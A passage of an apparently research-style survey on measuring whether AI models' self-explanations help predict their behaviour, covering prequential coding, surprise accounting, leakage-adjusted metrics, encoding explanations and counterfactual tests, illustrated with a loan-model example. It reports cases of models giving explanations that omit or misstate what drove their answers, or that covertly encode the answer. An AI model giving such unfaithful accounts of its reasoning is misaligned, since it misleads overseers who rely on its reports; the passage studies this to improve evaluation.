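In prequential coding, short for predictive sequential coding, the sender encodes the decisions one at a time without sending a rule. The receiver decodes each decision and learns from it before forecasting the next. The sender trains an identical predictor on the same decisions, so both sides always have the same forecasts and can use the same code. The total code length is the sum of the decisions' surprisals, each calculated before the predictor learns from that decision.

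Suppose a predictor without the sentence about income guesses at even odds for the first 40 applications. After that, it has learned enough to be right 80 percent of the time, and it states its confidence accurately. Encoding the decisions with this predictor takes 1 bit each for the first 40 and 0.722 bits each after that. With the sentence, every decision takes 0.722 bits from the start. The sentence therefore saves 11.1 bits over the first 40 applications and nothing afterwards. If the sentence itself takes 40 bits to encode, including it never shortens the whole description.

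Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *Rissanen Data Analysis*, use prequential coding to test whether additional information shortens the description of a dataset's labels. They train models on the labels in order, with and without the information, and compare the total code lengths. The code length corresponds to the area under the learning curve, so information that helps early in training shortens the code even if the model could eventually do without it.

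Retraining after every label would take too much computing time, so Perez and colleagues split the data into nine blocks and retrain only between blocks. They encode the first 64 labels by giving each possible label equal probability, and each later block is longer than the one before. To depend less on any one model, they train ten kinds and, for each block, use the one that gives the shortest code. Recording these choices adds about 27 bits in total.

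One of their tests used 10,000 pairs of sentences, each labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. People had marked the words that decided each label and written explanations. In one pair, the first sentence describes a man and a woman dancing in a crowd and the second describes them dancing alone. The explanation was "Being in a crowd means not alone". Both the marked words and the explanations greatly shortened the description of the labels, but the marked words shortened it more. Most of the benefit of the marked words remained when the researchers hid all the other words.

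Perez and colleagues do not count these explanations towards the description's length, since the sender and receiver both have them from the start. If they did, the explanations would be unlikely to save as many bits as they added. A label with three equally likely values takes only 1.58 bits to send, and an English sentence takes more. An explanation that applies to only one case may still be useful to a reader, but to shorten the total description it must help predict many cases. A general rule can do this, and so can a reason for one decision if it also helps to predict others.

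Their work on questions that require information from two paragraphs shows why the whole learning curve matters. They broke each question into smaller ones, used these to find the relevant paragraphs, and marked those paragraphs for the model. With a pretrained model, the marks helped most once the model had some grasp of the task, and less once it had seen enough examples to find the paragraphs itself. Some earlier studies measured only final performance and concluded that breaking up the questions helped little.

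These labels were correct answers, and people wrote the explanations. To test self-explanations, an experimenter would use the reference model's decisions as the labels and the model's own account of those decisions as the additional information.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, separate what a predictor has learned from what it still cannot predict. They take the prequential code length and subtract the number of cases times the final predictor's average surprisal on new cases. For the loan predictor without the sentence, the prequential code length for 100 applications is 83.3 bits. The final predictor would need 72.2 bits for 100 new applications, so the excess is 11.1 bits. If the reference model decided by tossing a coin, the prequential code and the code for 100 new decisions would both take 100 bits, so the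 excess would be about zero.

An earlier measure, surplus description length, instead subtracts the surprisal of the best possible predictor, which is usually unknown. Donoway and colleagues prove that their excess is never negative on average, as long as no training step is expected to make forecasts on new cases worse. They developed it to study whether fine-tuning, the additional training of an existing model, brings out an ability the model already has or teaches it a new one.

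Applied to explanations, the definition splits the saving into two amounts:

saving in code length = reduction in excess + number of cases × reduction in final surprisal.

If only the excess falls, the explanation has helped the predictor learn from fewer examples what it would have learned anyway by watching the reference model. If the final surprisal falls, the explanation has supplied something the predictor did not learn from the examples, and only this saving keeps growing with the number of cases.

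### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) counts bits in a similar way, but its explanations are mathematical arguments about a network's structure, not a model's reports about itself. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) defines total surprise as the surprise of the explanation plus the surprise that remains given the explanation. The surprise of the explanation is roughly the number of yes-or-no facts that had to turn out a certain way for it to hold. Unlike a proof, the argument may assume that parts of the network are unrelated until someone points out a connection.

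ARC demonstrates the method on a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. Its top and bottom halves receive the same eight inputs, and a final gate combines their results. The circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs, although its gates look random.

| Explanation | Bits for the explanation | Chance of TRUE | Bits for the 256 outputs | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.5 | 256 | 256 |
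| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 0.75 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 0.78125 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 1 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, each output could be TRUE or FALSE, so describing all 256 outputs takes 256 bits. The final gate could have been an AND or an OR, so specifying that it is an OR takes 1 bit. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of its four possible input pairs, so each TRUE now takes log₂(1/0.75), or 0.415 bits.

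The NOT gates follow a pattern too. At each of the eight circuit inputs, exactly one half of the circuit has a NOT gate. At each of the seven later connections, either both halves have one or neither does. The two halves therefore tend to disagree, although the tendency weakens from layer to layer, and the correlation between them is −0.125 at the final gate. This is an OR gate, which outputs FALSE only if both its inputs are FALSE, and the negative correlation lowers the chance of that from 0.25 to 0.21875. Stating the pattern takes 15 bits, one for each input or connection, and saves 15.08 bits.

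The bottom half also has an OR gate wherever the top half has an AND gate, and vice versa. There are seven such pairs, which take 7 bits to describe. In logic, swapping AND with OR and negating the inputs negates the output. The bottom half is therefore the negation of the top half, so one of them is always TRUE and no surprise remains. ARC had built the circuit by copying and negating a random top half, so there was no further pattern to find.

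The pattern of NOT gates contributed almost nothing by itself, but the complete explanation depends on it. A test that scores the sentences of a self-explanation one at a time could similarly undervalue a sentence that helps only in combination with another.

Minimum description length would give a different answer here. The shortest description of the 256 outputs is "always TRUE", which may take only a few bits and predicts every output, but doesn't explain why this particular circuit always outputs TRUE. In surprise accounting, the circuit is given, and the explanation consists of facts about its structure that make the outputs unsurprising. If a self-explanation were scored only on its predictions, "always TRUE" would get a perfect score.

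ARC has since applied the method to real networks, though only to tiny ones. The smallest example in ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) has ten parameters and finds the smaller of two numbers, with about one error in 13,000 cases. The explanation takes about 40 bits and leaves almost no surprise. Checking the signs and sizes of parameters takes 14 bits, and comparing coefficients in the network's formula takes another 4. The remaining 22 bits establish that the coefficients in each of two pairs are equal to within one part in 2,048.

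ARC considers a model fully understood when the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the model. ARC thinks the ten-parameter network plausibly meets this standard and that it more or less understands one with 32 parameters, but it has not managed to understand one with 432.

Its main goal has also changed. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes the search for explanations that let an algorithm estimate a network's average output at least as accurately as running the network on random inputs for the same computing time. These explanations may be as large as the network and just as unreadable for people. An explanation could pass such a test simply by stating the average, so ARC requires the algorithm to estimate averages in many randomly chosen contexts, much as the loan test uses counterfactual inputs.

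In 2026, ARC started a public contest to improve its estimation algorithms. Its new executive director announced in *Returning to ARC* that finding mechanistic explanations would be the main task for the next six months. One of its researchers writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that compression is ARC's best guess for how to communicate a network's structure. The researcher also admits that ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial problem of this kind.

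### How short can a complete explanation be?

Suzuki and Wang prove a lower limit on the length of a completely faithful explanation, meaning one that a fixed program can use to calculate the model's output probabilities to any desired precision. Because this definition concerns only behaviour, an explanation that gives a false account of the model's reasoning would still qualify if it led to the right probabilities. Suzuki and Wang note that their result can also cover the internal process if one counts the model's internal states as part of its output.

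They measure the difficulty of the task by conditional Kolmogorov complexity, *C*(*y* | *x*), which is the length of the shortest program that prints the correct output *y* when given the input *x*. Let *Q*(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the model gives to the correct output, and let ℓ be the length of the explanation in bits. Then, on average over inputs and correct outputs,

−log₂ *Q*(*y* | *x*) + ℓ + 2 log₂(ℓ + 1) ≥ *C*(*y* | *x*) + *c*,

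where *c* is a constant that does not depend on the model, the input or the output. The first term is the logarithm of what Suzuki and Wang call perplexity, and it is the surprisal of the correct output.

This follows from the two-part code. Anyone with a completely faithful explanation can calculate the model's probabilities and use them to decode the correct output from about −log₂ *Q*(*y* | *x*) bits. The explanation and these bits together form a program that prints *y*. The logarithmic term counts the extra bits needed to mark where the explanation ends. By definition, no program for *y* can be shorter than *C*(*y* | *x*).

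Suzuki and Wang conclude that a model cannot perform well in a complex environment and also have an explanation that is both completely faithful and understandable to people. They count an explanation as understandable only if it is short. Someone who read day and night at an average speed would get through about 4 billion bits a year, so reading the 56 billion bits of the small language model would take 14 years.

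How much the inequality rules out depends on the task. For a single loan decision, it rules out almost nothing, because a program that prints "Decline" is short whatever the application contains, so *C*(*y* | *x*) is small. "On this application, the model declines with probability 0.9" is a completely faithful explanation by Suzuki and Wang's definition, but it is only one line from a table of answers. The theorem allows a separate explanation for each input. Suzuki and Wang add that a general explanation must be at least about as long as the longest of these, but for a yes-or-no model that minimum is still very short.

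The limit becomes more useful if we treat 10,000 applications as one input and the 10,000 decisions as one output. We can also use the model's own decisions in place of the correct ones. If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, the surprisal is zero. A complete general explanation then cannot be much shorter than the shortest program that reproduces all 10,000 decisions.

Randomness can make a task complex without making the model hard to explain. Suppose the correct output is a new string of a million coin flips. Almost every such string has a complexity of about a million bits. The best possible model gives each flip even odds, so its surprisal is also a million bits. The statement "heads and tails are equally likely on every flip" explains this model completely. The four conditions conflict here only if good performance means low absolute surprisal, which no model could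 achieve on this task.

Suzuki and Wang acknowledge the worry that surprisal and complexity might cancel in this way, but reply that they do not in general. For example, a model that has memorised a directory of a million random ten-digit phone numbers has a surprisal close to zero, but no short program prints the numbers. A complete explanation of its answers needs about 33 million bits, the length of the directory.

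The constant *c* can also weaken the limit, because it depends on the program that interprets the explanation and can be as negative as that program is long. If the interpreter is a language model with 56 billion bits of parameters, the constant can lower the limit by up to 56 billion bits. The inequality may then rule out nothing, even for complicated behaviour. This makes sense, because an interpreter similar to the reference model may already contain most of what an explanation would have to supply. Nobody can calculate the limit exactly, since no algorithm computes Kolmogorov complexity.

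### Explanations that leave something out

Suzuki and Wang leave partial explanations, which are the kind people use, to future work. Their argument extends to partial explanations if we fix a predictor and let the shortest program use it without counting the predictor's length. The predictor's forecasts then replace the model's own probabilities, and no constant has to cover that length. The two-part total for a set of decisions still cannot be much less than the length of the shortest program that prints them with the predictor's help.

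Suppose this shortest program takes 5,000 bits for 10,000 loan decisions. A 40-bit explanation must then leave at least about 4,950 bits of surprisal, or about half a bit per decision. But if the predictor needed 10,000 bits without the explanation, the explanation could still save up to about 5,050. An explanation can therefore be very incomplete and still save more than a hundred times its own length. The inequality shows that short self-explanations cannot make complicated behaviour fully predictable, but it does not show that they are useless.

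Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use, but description length favours the parts that occur often. Donoway and colleagues similarly note that in training, structure that concerns rare inputs contributes little to average performance. Suppose the loan model refuses everyone from one small town, and one application in a thousand comes from there. If a 40-bit sentence about this rule saves 1 bit on each of those applications, it takes 40,000 applications overall to save as many bits as it adds. A regulator might still value that sentence more than any sentence about income. An experimenter can account for this by including more applicants from the town in the test or giving their decisions more weight, but the bit counts do not determine how much weight is right.

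## How can an explanation score well just by giving away the answer?

Suppose the loan model explains a refusal by writing "I declined this application." The sentence is true and reveals the decision, but it gives no reason for it. With explanations like this, a predictor that started at even odds goes from 50 to 100 percent accuracy and saves 1 bit per application, which is the maximum. An explanation that gives away the answer without showing what produced it is an example of leakage.

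Leakage can ruin any test in which the predictor forecasts the same decision that the explanation is about. In *RORA*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer. One question is whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, and the human-written explanation lists relevant facts, such as that Norris is a person and that people can ride horses. Such explanations gave a trained predictor 0.121 nats of usable information about the answer, beyond what it got from the question. The sentence "The answer is True" (or "False") gave it 0.673 nats, almost all of the 0.693 nats in a yes-or-no answer when both options are equally likely.

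Good explanations usually reveal the answer, so throwing out every explanation that does so would not help. "The income was too low" reveals that a loan was denied, because it would make no sense as a reason for approving one. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, estimate that human-written explanations give away the answer for about 85 percent of a set of commonsense questions and about 97 percent of a set of sentence pairs. They want to know what else the explanation contributes, and do not count giving away the answer as a fault.

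### Averaging over leaking and non-leaking explanations

Hase and colleagues train a language model to predict the reference model's output. During training they sometimes withhold the input and sometimes the explanation, so the same predictor can work from the input, the explanation, or both. If it predicts the output correctly from the explanation alone, they classify the explanation as leaking.

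Each case then gets a gain of 1 if the predictor is right only when it has the explanation as well as the input, −1 if it is right only without the explanation, and 0 otherwise. Let *G*₁ be the average gain for leaking explanations and *G*₀ the average for the others. Leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) is

LAS = ½ (*G*₀ + *G*₁).

LAS gives equal weight to the leaking and non-leaking groups, however many explanations each contains. Suppose 90 of 100 loan explanations leak and raise prediction accuracy by 50 percentage points, while the other 10 lower it by 10 points. The ordinary simulatability gain is 44 points, but LAS is 20.

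The adjustment changed the results considerably. One model wrote its explanations without taking its own answer into account. On the sentence pairs, a predictor given these explanations was right 93.7 percent of the time, yet LAS was −15.8 points, because the explanations that didn't leak the answer tended to mislead the predictor. Human-written explanations scored 4.3 points on the same task and 14.7 on the commonsense questions. The best model, which wrote a separate explanation for every possible answer before choosing one, scored 6.7 and 10.3.

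Three of the researchers also did the predictor's task on 600 cases. Their judgements of which explanations leaked had a rank correlation of 0.53 with the language model's, and the correlation for the gains was 0.29. The researchers could infer the answer from 87 of the 214 explanations that the language model classed as non-leaking. Crowd workers rated other explanations for quality, and their ratings had no clear relation to LAS. The best guide to a high rating was whether the explanation alone gave away the answer.

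LAS reduces the weight of leaking explanations but still gives them credit for the leak. The predictor will nearly always be right when it sees such an explanation, so *G*₁ is roughly the share of those cases that it would get wrong without the explanation. "I declined this application" gets full credit. If every explanation leaks, there are no cases from which to calculate *G*₀, so LAS is undefined.

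### Subtracting a restatement

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, compare each explanation with a vacuous one that merely combines the question and the answer. For a question about where to keep mushrooms fresh, the vacuous explanation is that mushrooms can stay fresh in the refrigerator. Write *R* for this restatement, *E* for the real explanation and *Y* for the answer. The score is the usable information that *E* adds to *R*:

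REV = *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *R*) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *R*, *E*).

To estimate it, Chen and colleagues train one predictor on restatements and another on restatements with human-written explanations.

On ECQA, a set of commonsense questions, human-written explanations scored 0.79. Explanations that a model wrote for the correct answer scored 0.78, and those it wrote along with its own answer scored between 0.56 and 0.58. Human judges who looked at 230 of the questions ranked the four kinds of explanation in the same order. Human-written explanations for the sentence pairs scored only 0.08, since many follow a template such as "A implies B".

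REV does not depend on whether the answer is right. When GPT-3 and LaMDA, two older language models, reasoned before answering commonsense questions, their explanations had average REV scores of 0.92 and 0.99, although GPT-3 got 77 percent of the questions right and LaMDA 59 percent. Giving credit to explanations of wrong answers is an advantage when forecasting a model, because its mistakes need explaining too, but Chen and colleagues list it as a limitation.

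But the restatement contains the answer. In the loan example it would be "The bank refused to lend 20,000 to an applicant with an income of 24,000." A competent predictor is certain of the refusal after reading this sentence, so a full account of the bank's rule scores zero, just like "I declined this application." REV can still be positive for the mushroom question because the predictor sees the restatement without the original question or the list of possible answers, and may not know which word is the answer. The score may therefore partly reflect how well an explanation identifies that word.

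### Training the predictor to ignore the giveaway

RORA aims to remove the leaking part of the explanation and measure the usable information in the rest:

RORA = *I*ᵥ(*E* without its leaking part → *Y* | *X*).

Words that give away the answer are usually hard to delete cleanly from a text, so Jiang and colleagues train the predictor to disregard them. They first train a separate model to guess the answer from the explanation alone. They keep this model very simple, on the theory that it can then pick up giveaways but cannot follow reasoning. A standard attribution method calculates how much each word contributes to the model's guesses, and words whose average contribution exceeds a threshold count as leaks.

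A second model then rewrites the marked words once for each possible answer, which produces several versions of the dataset. In one version the explanations end with "The answer is True" and in another with "The answer is False", whatever the correct answer is. The word has therefore stopped being a clue. Finally, Jiang and colleagues train the predictor on all versions together and minimise

the sum over versions of *L* + *λ* (d*L*/d*w*)².

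Here *L* is the predictor's average surprisal on one version, and *w* scales its output scores, with the derivative taken at *w* = 1. The derivative is zero if making the predictor more or less confident would not improve its forecasts on that version. The penalty, with strength *λ*, thus pushes the predictor towards clues that work equally well in every version. The score is the average log-probability that this predictor gives to the correct answers, minus the same average for a predictor that sees only the questions.

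The table gives their results on StrategyQA. The second column is usable information with no correction for leakage.

| Explanation | No correction | LAS | REV | RORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts | 0.121 | 0.024 | −0.038 | 0.115 |
| Relevant facts and the answer | 0.673 | undefined | 0.145 | 0.119 |
| Question and answer restated | 0.505 | 0.131 | −0.005 | 0.043 |
| The answer only | 0.673 | undefined | 0.147 | 0.038 |

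The columns have different scales, so scores can only be compared within a column. RORA is the only measure here that scores both sets of facts well above both kinds of empty explanation. It also agreed better with human ratings of how much new information four models' explanations contained. Its correlation with the individual ratings was 0.36, compared with 0.05 for REV.

The scores separated good explanations from restatements less clearly on ECQA. Good human-written explanations scored 1.30, but restatements still scored 0.33, not far below the 0.40 for an older and poorer set of human-written explanations. The result also depends on the strength of the penalty, *λ*. When *λ* was above 100, the predictor began to stop using useful content as well, and all the scores fell towards zero.

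A more basic problem is that RORA identifies leaks by how easily they predict the answer, and a genuine reason can predict it just as easily. If the loan model refuses most people because of low income and its explanations give that reason, the word "low" will appear almost only in explanations of refusals. The simple model will mark it as a leak, the rewriting will add it to explanations of approvals, and the predictor will learn to ignore the true reason. The theory behind the weak model suits questions that need several steps of reasoning better than decisions that follow a simple rule.

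### Forecasting other applications

LAS, REV and RORA all score an explanation against the answer to the input it explains. Only LAS was designed around the reference model's own outputs. REV and RORA use predictors trained on correct answers, and Jiang and colleagues told the models which answers to explain. These scores are therefore weak evidence of whether a self-explanation helps predict what the model will do next.

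The loan test has a different target, the decisions on 100 other applications. "I declined this application" states none of them, but it can still help because a model often treats similar applicants alike. Suppose the model refuses 80 of the 100 new applicants, and a predictor without the original decision starts at even odds. After reading the sentence, the predictor gives refusal a probability of 0.8 every time. It gets 80 right instead of 50 and saves 27.8 bits, as much as the sentence about income saved in the original test.

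The loan test prevents this by showing the predictor the original decision on both passes, so the sentence adds nothing. Mayne and colleagues do the same in their main experiment, but they also tried a baseline in which the predictor saw only the new input. Against that weaker baseline, the smallest Qwen 3 model, Qwen3-0.6B, showed the largest gain of the Qwen 3 models, even though its explanations had done poorly in the main experiment. This model gave almost the same answer to every question in a dataset, which a predictor could learn from a single answer without an explanation.

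Some earlier work on counterfactual inputs measured only how accurate the forecasts were with the explanation, without a baseline. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) added a baseline for both people and language models.

A text that gives no reason may help even a predictor that has been given the original decision. "I declined this application without hesitation" suggests that a small change would not reverse the decision, which helps a predictor that overpredicts reversals. Mayne and colleagues' predictors had this bias. When the reference model's answer stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a change in 17 to 39 percent of cases without the explanation, depending on the predictor, and in 12 to 20 percent with it. Some of that improvement could come from any text that supports the original answer.

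Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each self-explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. Measured as a share of the largest possible gain, between 88 and 95 percent of the gain remained, depending on the model family. Most of the gain therefore does not require the reference model's own explanation. Perhaps different models decide for similar reasons, or perhaps any argument for the original answer makes the predictor's guesses more stable. The swap does not distinguish between these possibilities. A text that defends the answer without giving reasons would be a useful third condition.

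The way an experimenter withholds the explanation also matters. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examines a related task, in which a predictor reads a description of a feature inside a neural network and predicts which words in a snippet of text activate it. A predictor trained with descriptions scored 0.526, but kept only 12 percent of that score when given a blank description. The same kind of predictor trained without any descriptions scored 0.438, or 83 percent as much. The blank-description test was a poor measure of what a predictor could do without descriptions, because the first predictor had never seen a blank one in training. Both predictors did worse than betting on the middle of the snippet, which scored 0.716.

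### When the choice of what to mention is a code

An explanation can also give away an answer it never states. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, found this in L2X, a feature attribution method that trains two networks together. One selects pixels from an image as the explanation, and the other has to recognise the image from those pixels alone. On handwritten digits, the second network was right 96.0 percent of the time after seeing a single pixel.

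The position of a single pixel can encode which digit someone wrote, even though the pixel itself doesn't show it. These images have 784 pixels, so the position of one pixel can carry up to 9.6 bits, and identifying one of ten digits takes only about 3.3 bits. The first network had in effect recognised the digit and encoded the result in the position of the pixel it selected.

Jethani and colleagues proposed a test called EVAL-X to detect this. They trained a new network on randomly selected pixels, whose positions carry no information about the answer, and then gave it the pixels that the explanation method selected. Accuracy for L2X fell to 11.4 percent, about the same as guessing.

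*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) gives an example of a less obvious code of this kind, which can be adapted to loans. Suppose a model uses income to decide on large loans and job history to decide on small ones, and follows the relevant entry 90 percent of the time. Half the loans are large, half the applicants have a good income and, independently, half have a good job history. The model's explanation shows the income for large loans and the job history for small ones, but never mentions the size of the loan.

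A reader who sees only this explanation can predict 90 percent of the decisions, which amounts to 0.531 bits per decision. Across all loans, income alone predicts only 70 percent of the decisions, or 0.119 bits. The other 0.412 bits come from the model's selection of income to show, which lets the reader infer that the loan is large.

Puli and colleagues define this formally. Let *S* be 1 if the explanation selects a particular entry, or set of entries, and 0 otherwise. The explanation encodes the answer if *Y* still depends on *S* once the reader knows the values of those entries. They measure this dependence as the mutual information between *Y* and *S* given those values. Their score, STRIPE-X, is the EVAL-X score minus this mutual information multiplied by a large weight.

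The penalty is necessary because EVAL-X alone can score an encoding explanation above one that doesn't encode. In the loan example, the explanation that switches between entries scores −0.44 nats on EVAL-X, and the one that always shows income scores −0.61. The switching explanation has 0.10 nats of dependence, so with the weight of 20 that Puli and colleagues use, its score falls to −2.48, while the other stays at −0.61.

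Language models also leave out such conditions. Puli and colleagues gave Llama 3 short reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", followed by either "that is it" or an instruction to swap the adjectives. They asked the model for the sentiment about the film and all the words that determined it. In more than 70 percent of cases, the model listed the adjective that described the film but left out the sentence that determined which adjective that was. Having readers predict the model's answers on other inputs could expose this omission, since they would not expect from the explanation that the last sentence mattered.

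Anyone who knows how EVAL-X works can also construct explanations to suit it. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023), Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues chose ten words from each film review by how strongly they were associated with the label a model had predicted. They used nothing else about the model, so the selection could not show how it had reached its prediction. The words still scored 83.7 percent, too high to be classed as a code under the researchers' threshold.

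Having the predictor forecast the model's decisions on other inputs does not always solve the problem. Suppose the loan model refuses some applicants for low income and others for missed payments, but its explanations always swap the two reasons. A predictor trained on enough of these explanations will learn that "income" means missed payments, and will forecast new decisions as well as if the explanations had been accurate. Mutual information is also the same in both cases, because reversible recoding does not change it.

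To tell a code from a reason, an experimenter therefore also needs a predictor that understands the explanation in its ordinary sense. EVAL-X approximates this for selected pixels or words by training on random selections. For written explanations, an experimenter can use a predictor that has never trained on the reference model's explanations. LAS doesn't meet this condition, because its predictor trains on them. REV's predictors learn from human-written explanations, so they have less chance to pick up a code peculiar to one model. Puli and colleagues leave a formal test for codes in written explanations to future work.

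## Which test inputs and which predictor give an estimate worth trusting?

Predicting the model's behaviour on other inputs guards against rewarding an explanation that merely repeats the answer, but the experimenter still has to choose the inputs and the predictor. Changing the predictor can double the measured benefit of the same explanations.

Mayne and colleagues used the same protocol as the loan test, in which predictors make a forecast first without the explanation and then with it. The predictors were five language models, and each gave its forecasts without probabilities.

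Let *A*₀ be the predictors' accuracy without the explanation and *A*₁ their accuracy with it. Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG) is

NSG = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) ÷ (1 − *A*₀).

NSG divides the ordinary simulatability gain by the largest gain possible, so it measures the share of the predictors' errors that the explanation removes, net of any new errors it causes.

| Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Gain in points | NSG |
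|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 30 | 60% |
| 70% | 80% | 10 | 33% |
| 85% | 95% | 10 | 67% |
| 97% | 98% | 1 | 33% |
| 97% | 96% | −1 | −33% |

A 10-point gain counts for twice as much in NSG from a baseline of 85 percent as from 70 percent. NSG becomes unstable as the baseline approaches 100 percent. In a test with 100 inputs, the last two rows differ by two forecasts. NSG has a maximum of 100 percent but no minimum, so a fall from 97 to 87 percent gives an NSG of −333 percent. At a baseline of 100 percent, NSG is undefined.

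Averaging the predictors' NSGs can give a different result from averaging their accuracies first and then computing the NSG. Suppose one predictor improves from 70 to 80 percent and another falls from 98 to 97 percent. Their separate NSGs are 33 and −50 percent, which average to −8 percent. If we average the accuracies first, the NSG is 28 percent. Mayne and colleagues average the accuracies first, and their baselines lie between 64 and 75 percent, where the ratio is fairly stable.

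In the original loan test (top row), NSG is 60 percent, but a well-calibrated predictor saves only 27.8 percent of the bits, so the two percentages are not interchangeable.

### Questions written to suit the explanation

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, were the first to run counterfactual tests on free-form written explanations. In one example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people seldom eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but when asked, it answered that pork belly is not hard to find.

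For each explanation, language models wrote up to ten new questions that the explanation seemed to settle. Human annotators then judged what answer, if any, the explanation implied. The researchers discarded the questions with no implied answer and calculated two scores from the rest:

precision = share of these questions on which the model gives the implied answer

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of these questions.

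"Muslims do not eat pork" is less general than "humans do not eat meat" because it answers a narrower range of questions. Generality and precision were almost uncorrelated.

On the yes-or-no questions of StrategyQA, precision was about 77 percent for GPT-3.5 and 81 to 84 percent for GPT-4. It was 85 to 93 percent on a task where the models chose the more helpful of two replies and GPT-4 replaced the annotators. As a check, the researchers made models justify the answer they had rejected, and precision on StrategyQA fell from 83.4 to 38.2 percent. Their main finding was that precision had almost no correlation with how plausible people found an explanation (0.01, compared with 0.39 between different people's plausibility ratings). Training models to write explanations that people like may therefore not improve precision.

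A precision of 80 percent is hard to interpret without a baseline, because a predictor who had seen only the original answer might have done nearly as well. Chen and colleagues discarded about 41 percent of the StrategyQA questions because the explanation implied no answer, so an explanation was not penalized for leaving out a factor that matters. If the loan model refuses everyone from one town but gives low income as the reason, questions written to suit that explanation will vary the income and probably never mention the town.

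Some of the questions also test what the model knows about the world. Chen and colleagues showed language models how to write follow-up questions with an example about whether a bee hummingbird could balance a scale with a pea on it. The explanation is that it could not, because the bird weighs about 2 grams and the pea about 1 gram. The follow-up question is whether a pea could balance a dollar bill, and the expected answer is yes, because a dollar bill also weighs about a gram.

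Mayne and colleagues object that this forecast requires knowing what the reference model believes about the weight of a dollar bill. If the model believes the bill weighs half a gram, it will answer no while reasoning exactly as it said it did. Chen and colleagues knew about this problem, but checking the model's beliefs for every question would have taken too long, so they told annotators to follow the explanation wherever it applied and fill any gaps with ordinary human knowledge. This makes the annotators' task clear, but a forecast may still be wrong because the annotator and the model hold different factual beliefs.

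### Small edits and real records

When the test input is a slightly changed version of the original, the predictor needs few new facts. But some earlier tests make the change by inserting a random word before a verb or an adjective. Most such words are irrelevant to the decision, and the answer may change for reasons that no explanation would mention. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that even removing a comma can change a model's output.

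*Walk the Talk?* (2025) works with concepts instead of words, comparing those that most affect a model's answers with those its explanations mention. Mayne and colleagues point out that changing one concept at a time misses interactions, such as a low income that matters only for a large loan. Such changes can also produce impossible cases. When they applied the method to breast cancer records, one patient's age changed from the sixties to the thirties, but the text still put her menopause at 40 or later.

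Their own method pairs existing records. They first convert numbers to ranges, such as ages 40 to 50. For each record, they find others that differ in at most two features, choosing among these so that the true outcomes are mixed. The final test has 1,000 pairs from each of seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and staff turnover. Because the counterfactuals come from the data, they can vary two features at once without producing a patient who could not exist.

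The data are only partly "real", since the staff turnover records are synthetic and a program generated the self-driving car dilemmas in the seventh dataset. Converting numbers to ranges hides exact thresholds. If the loan model refuses everyone below 25,000 and the lowest range runs to 30,000, no explanation can help the predictor tell which applicants in that range fall below the threshold. Records with fewer than ten close neighbours cannot serve as originals. This excludes unusual cases, which may be the ones a regulator most wants explained.

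The limit of two features also affects the result. When Mayne and colleagues raised the maximum distance from one feature to three and then five, Qwen3-32B's NSG fell at each step. This is expected, because a local explanation should be less useful at greater distances, but it means that NSGs measured at different distances are not comparable.

Questions in ordinary language usually don't come with a ready-made table of similar inputs to test on. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* therefore compared questions that language models wrote freely with questions made by fixed kinds of edit, such as replacing a key term with a related one, changing "all" to "some", or adding a supporting fact. Explanations usually helped a weaker predictor most on questions with a replaced term, while changes such as "all" to "some" were among the edits where they most helped a stronger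 one. Questions with an added fact were of little use with the stronger predictor, because it could already predict many of the answers without an explanation.

Hong and Roth regard the kind of question with the largest gain as the most informative test. That is reasonable for comparing explanations, but it would overstate how much explanations help in general, because it selects the cases where they help most. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model's users and developers should decide which counterfactuals they care about. A bank, for example, could use the applications it receives and add rare cases if they matter.

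### Alternative inputs from the model itself

The choice of inputs matters even for tests that use no predictor. A classical test of sufficiency deletes everything in the input except the words that an explanation cites. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes the result as the drop in the model's score for its original answer. Little or no drop means the cited words were enough. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) applies a related test to self-explanations, asking models to pick their three most important factors from a fixed list. The models did not reliably pick the three strongest.

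Deletion produces odd inputs, such as a loan application that lists only an income. It also fails for free-text explanations that do not cite particular words. *What LLMs explain is not what they believe* (Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath, 2026) extends the idea of sufficiency to any explanation. Its definition uses all the other inputs that could have had the same explanation. The explanation is sufficient if the model's outputs on those inputs, taken together, have the same distribution as its output on the original.

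If a model's output varies across inputs that share an explanation, that explanation can provably be sufficient under one input distribution and insufficient under another, depending on how common each of those inputs is.

Suppose the loan model refuses applicants who earn less than 25,000 unless they ask for less than 10,000, and the explanation is "The income is below 25,000". At a branch where everyone asks for 10,000 or more, the model refuses every applicant who fits the explanation, so the explanation is sufficient. At a branch where half of the applicants who fit it ask for less than 10,000, the model refuses only the other half, so the same explanation of the same model is insufficient. If the model refused everyone who earned less than 25,000, whatever the loan, the explanation would be sufficient at every branch.

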